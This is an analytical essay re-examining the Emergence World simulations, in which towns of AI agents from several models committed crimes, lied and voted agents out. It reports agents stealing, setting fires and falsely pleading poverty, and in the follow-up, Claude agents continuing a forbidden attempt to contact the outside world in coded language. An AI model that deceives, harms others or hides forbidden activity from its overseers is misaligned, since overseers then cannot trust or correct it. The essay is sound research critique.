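*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five parallel towns of ten agents each. Four towns ran one model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini). The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. Every town had the same ten characters in the same roles, so readers can compare how a character behaved with different models or different neighbours.

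### Energy, credits and crimes

Each agent lost energy constantly and died if its energy reached zero. Agents spent credits to recharge. They started with three credits and earned more by presenting their recent work and winning the other agents' votes for a grant. They could also give credits to each other or steal them.

A town could also remove an agent if 70% of its agents voted to do so. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own post about the study, reports that an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

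Akkil and colleagues counted a crime each time an agent punched another agent, stole credits or set fire to a building. Threats, lies and failed attempts did not count. A theft took all the victim's credits, up to ten, which could leave the victim unable to recharge. A fire closed a building for four hours.

The instructions called these acts illegal but also gave agents reasons to commit them. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and the instructions listed punching as one way to do this. The role description for Anchor, the conflict mediator, recommended "physical confrontations", and the one for Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, included "Take what you can". The crime counts therefore show how models respond to contradictory instructions, and may be a poor measure of how often they would break rules without such encouragement.

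### Crimes and deaths in each town

The table combines the crime totals from Emergence AI's post with the number of agent-days. An agent-day is one day lived by one agent.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 | Agent-days | Crimes per agent-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 150 | 0 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 150 | 4.6 |
| Grok | 183 | 0 | at most 40 | at least 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | at most 70 | at least 0.03 |
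| Mixed | 352 | 3 | about 122 | about 2.9 |

All the Grok agents died within four days and all the GPT-5-mini agents within seven. The Grok town had about a quarter as many crimes as the Gemini town, but while its agents were alive, they committed crimes at least as fast as the Gemini agents did.

The mixed town's rate is a rough estimate, based on the assumption that the seven deaths happened around day 11, when the crime count levelled off. If they happened on day 6 on average, the rate would be 4.0.

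The number of crimes in a town was a poor predictor of survival. The Gemini town had the most crimes and no deaths, while the GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but all its agents died because they failed to do what they needed to stay alive. The crime count also does not measure severity, since a punch and a theft that leaves its victim without credits each count as one crime.

### What the uniform towns predict

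Emergence AI suggests that the mixed town's intermediate result may mean that diversity partly restrains escalation. But a mixture of peaceful and violent models would land between the extremes even if the models had no effect on each other. The better comparison is with the average of the uniform towns, weighted by how many agents of each model the mixed town had:

0.3 × 683 + 0.3 × 183 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 260 crimes

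The mixed town had 352 crimes, so the composition effect is +92. However, Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and they do not explain the difference. The breakdown also lists 28 fires set by the agent Flora, but they report 56 in their account of events.

The choice of unit also matters. The last row of the next table shows each model's crime rate per action in its own town, multiplied by the number of actions its agents took in the mixed town. Some of the figures used were calculated back from rounded rates.

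| Measure | Predicted from uniform towns | Mixed town, if 352 crimes | Mixed town, if 237 crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes in the whole run | 260 | 352 | 237 |
| Crimes per agent-day | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Crimes for the same number of actions | 385 | 352 | 237 |

The mixed town had between 38% less and 35% more crime than predicted, depending on the count and unit used, so the published figures don't show whether mixing models raised or lowered crime. The mixed town had three survivors, somewhat fewer than the five predicted from the uniform towns.

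Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime levelled off in the mixed town because it had reached saturation or because the agents developed some restraint. A simpler possibility is that the main offenders died. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown. If they were among the seven agents that died, crime would have nearly stopped even if the surviving agents had not become more restrained.

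### The same model among different neighbours

Akkil and colleagues also compared how often each model broke the rules in the two settings.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Claude's entire increase came from one agent, the risk researcher Kade. In the Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. In the mixed town, Flora began burning buildings on day 4 and by day 10 had burned Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora and twice stole Flora's credits. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the threat would not count as a crime under the study's definition. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations.

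Emergence AI's post presents this as a sign that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Kade's behaviour is equally consistent with a fixed rule, "retaliate only after repeated attacks". An agent that always followed this rule would look entirely peaceful in the Claude town, where nobody attacked anyone, and would act as Kade did in the mixed town without learning anything from its neighbours. Stealing from an agent that had done Kade no harm would have been better evidence of a new norm.

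The numbers are also very small, so Kade's clean record in the Claude town could be luck. At Kade's rate in the mixed town, 1,826 actions would produce 1.3 violations on average, and none about 26% of the time.

Grok's behavior changed much more. Its three agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions. At the rate in the Grok-only town, they would have committed about 105. Akkil and colleagues think a mostly law-abiding population restrained them.

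But the roles Grok was given may explain some of the fall. In the mixed town, Grok ran the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Gemini ran Anchor and Flora, who had both been in the fights that started the violence in the Grok town. The published comparison is between Grok's three roles in the mixed town and all ten roles in the Grok town.

Retaliation could explain more of it. On the first day of the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back in the same minute. Flora robbed Anchor a little over an hour later. If Grok agents fought only with other Grok agents, each would have two possible opponents in the mixed town instead of nine. Their crime rate would then fall by 78% even if they responded to provocation in the same way. It actually fell by about 90%.

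Lying followed a different pattern from crime. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible deception, then checked the flagged claims against the towns' records. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none. At that rate, the two Claude agents in the mixed town would have produced between three and four cases, but the audit confirmed no deception by either. Gemini agents deceived more in the mixed town, where three of them produced 10 confirmed deceptions, compared with 5 by ten agents in their own town. These counts come from few separate episodes, because the same plea sent to five agents counts five times. Still, they show that agents lied even in a town without crime, and that a model can behave better in a mixed population on one measure and worse on another.

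### Whether safety belongs to the population

Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety must be a property of the whole "ecosystem" of agents, not just of each model. There is good evidence for a modest version of this claim. An evaluator who tested Grok only with its own copies would have overestimated its violation rate in the mixed town tenfold, and one who tested Claude only with its own copies would not have seen it retaliate.

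Violation rates still depended heavily on the model. Gemini had the highest rate in both settings and Claude had the lowest. In the mixed town, where all the agents had the same neighbours, Gemini's rate was about 100 times Claude's. Replacing Flora and Mira would have been a good first step towards reducing crime there.

Differences in model and population leave much of the variation in violation rates unexplained. Flora and Anchor both ran Gemini in the same town, but Flora committed violations in 7.8% of its actions and Anchor in 0.6%. Anchor had the lower rate even though its role was the one that recommended physical confrontation.

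Emergence AI says it does not present its findings as causal claims about the models. It also has a stake in the conclusion, since it promotes formally verified safety systems as the remedy for agents that training cannot fully control.

The study provides less evidence about capability. Akkil and colleagues chose mostly cheaper models to limit the cost of running agents for days, and did not measure how skilled each one was at life in the town. The GPT-5-mini agents may have died because they could not plan for their own survival. The difference in crime between Claude and Gemini seems to reflect disposition more than capability, since all the agents were able to punch someone.

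### Repeated runs and later towns

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found broadly the same outcome, but they published figures from only one representative run per town. Readers therefore can't tell how much the totals vary between runs, or whether 352 crimes is unusual for a mixed town.

Suppose the crime total varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 100 in every town. Detecting a composition effect of 92 crimes with 80% probability would take about 12 runs of each of the five towns, or 60 in all. The follow-up study used nearly 50 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, according to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*. At that rate, 60 runs would need roughly 400 billion tokens.

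Emergence AI released that follow-up, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes eight towns that ran for 16 days, seven with one model each and one with a mixture. The models were newer and mostly stronger, and included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

The Grok town again died out on the fourth day, this time after its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. The same outcome with two versions of Grok suggests that the first collapse was not a fluke. Agents running the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek saved cautiously and used the town's bank heavily, both in uniform towns and in the mixed one.

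In the follow-up, the researchers also staged shocks, so it does not exactly repeat the first study. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, mentions phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. The press accounts include no crime totals to compare with those from May.

Satya Nitta, Emergence AI's chief executive, told La Nación that the team had expected more capable models to be safer. Nitta said the most obvious misbehaviour did disappear, but subtler kinds replaced it. In the Claude town, for example, agents wanted to contact the world outside the simulation, which the researchers had forbidden. They stopped using the word "contact" and continued in code. The agents in that town all ran on the same model, so the example concerns their level of capability, not a gap between them.

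### Strong and weak versions of one model

Neither study mixed strong and weak versions of one model. Such a test could use Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, as Anthropic's office market did, or copies of a single model with half limited to fewer turns per hour. Either way, the strong and weak agents would need to swap roles between runs, because some roles give an agent more reason to fight.

The outcome is hard to predict because of how agents earn credits. Strong agents might win most of the grants, leaving weak ones to steal or die, or they might keep the weak ones alive with gifts. Agents in the original mixed town gave away an average of 4.4 credits per agent per day, compared with 0.8 in the Claude town and 1.4 in the Gemini town. Yet seven of them died, and the three survivors' wealth was very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59 (0 means equal wealth, and 0.67 is the maximum for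 three agents).

Of the 45 pairs of agents in the mixed town, 8 shared a model and 37 did not. Comparing the crime rates for the two kinds of pair would be useful. Akkil and colleagues have released their logs, so other researchers could do this without new runs by counting who attacked whom.
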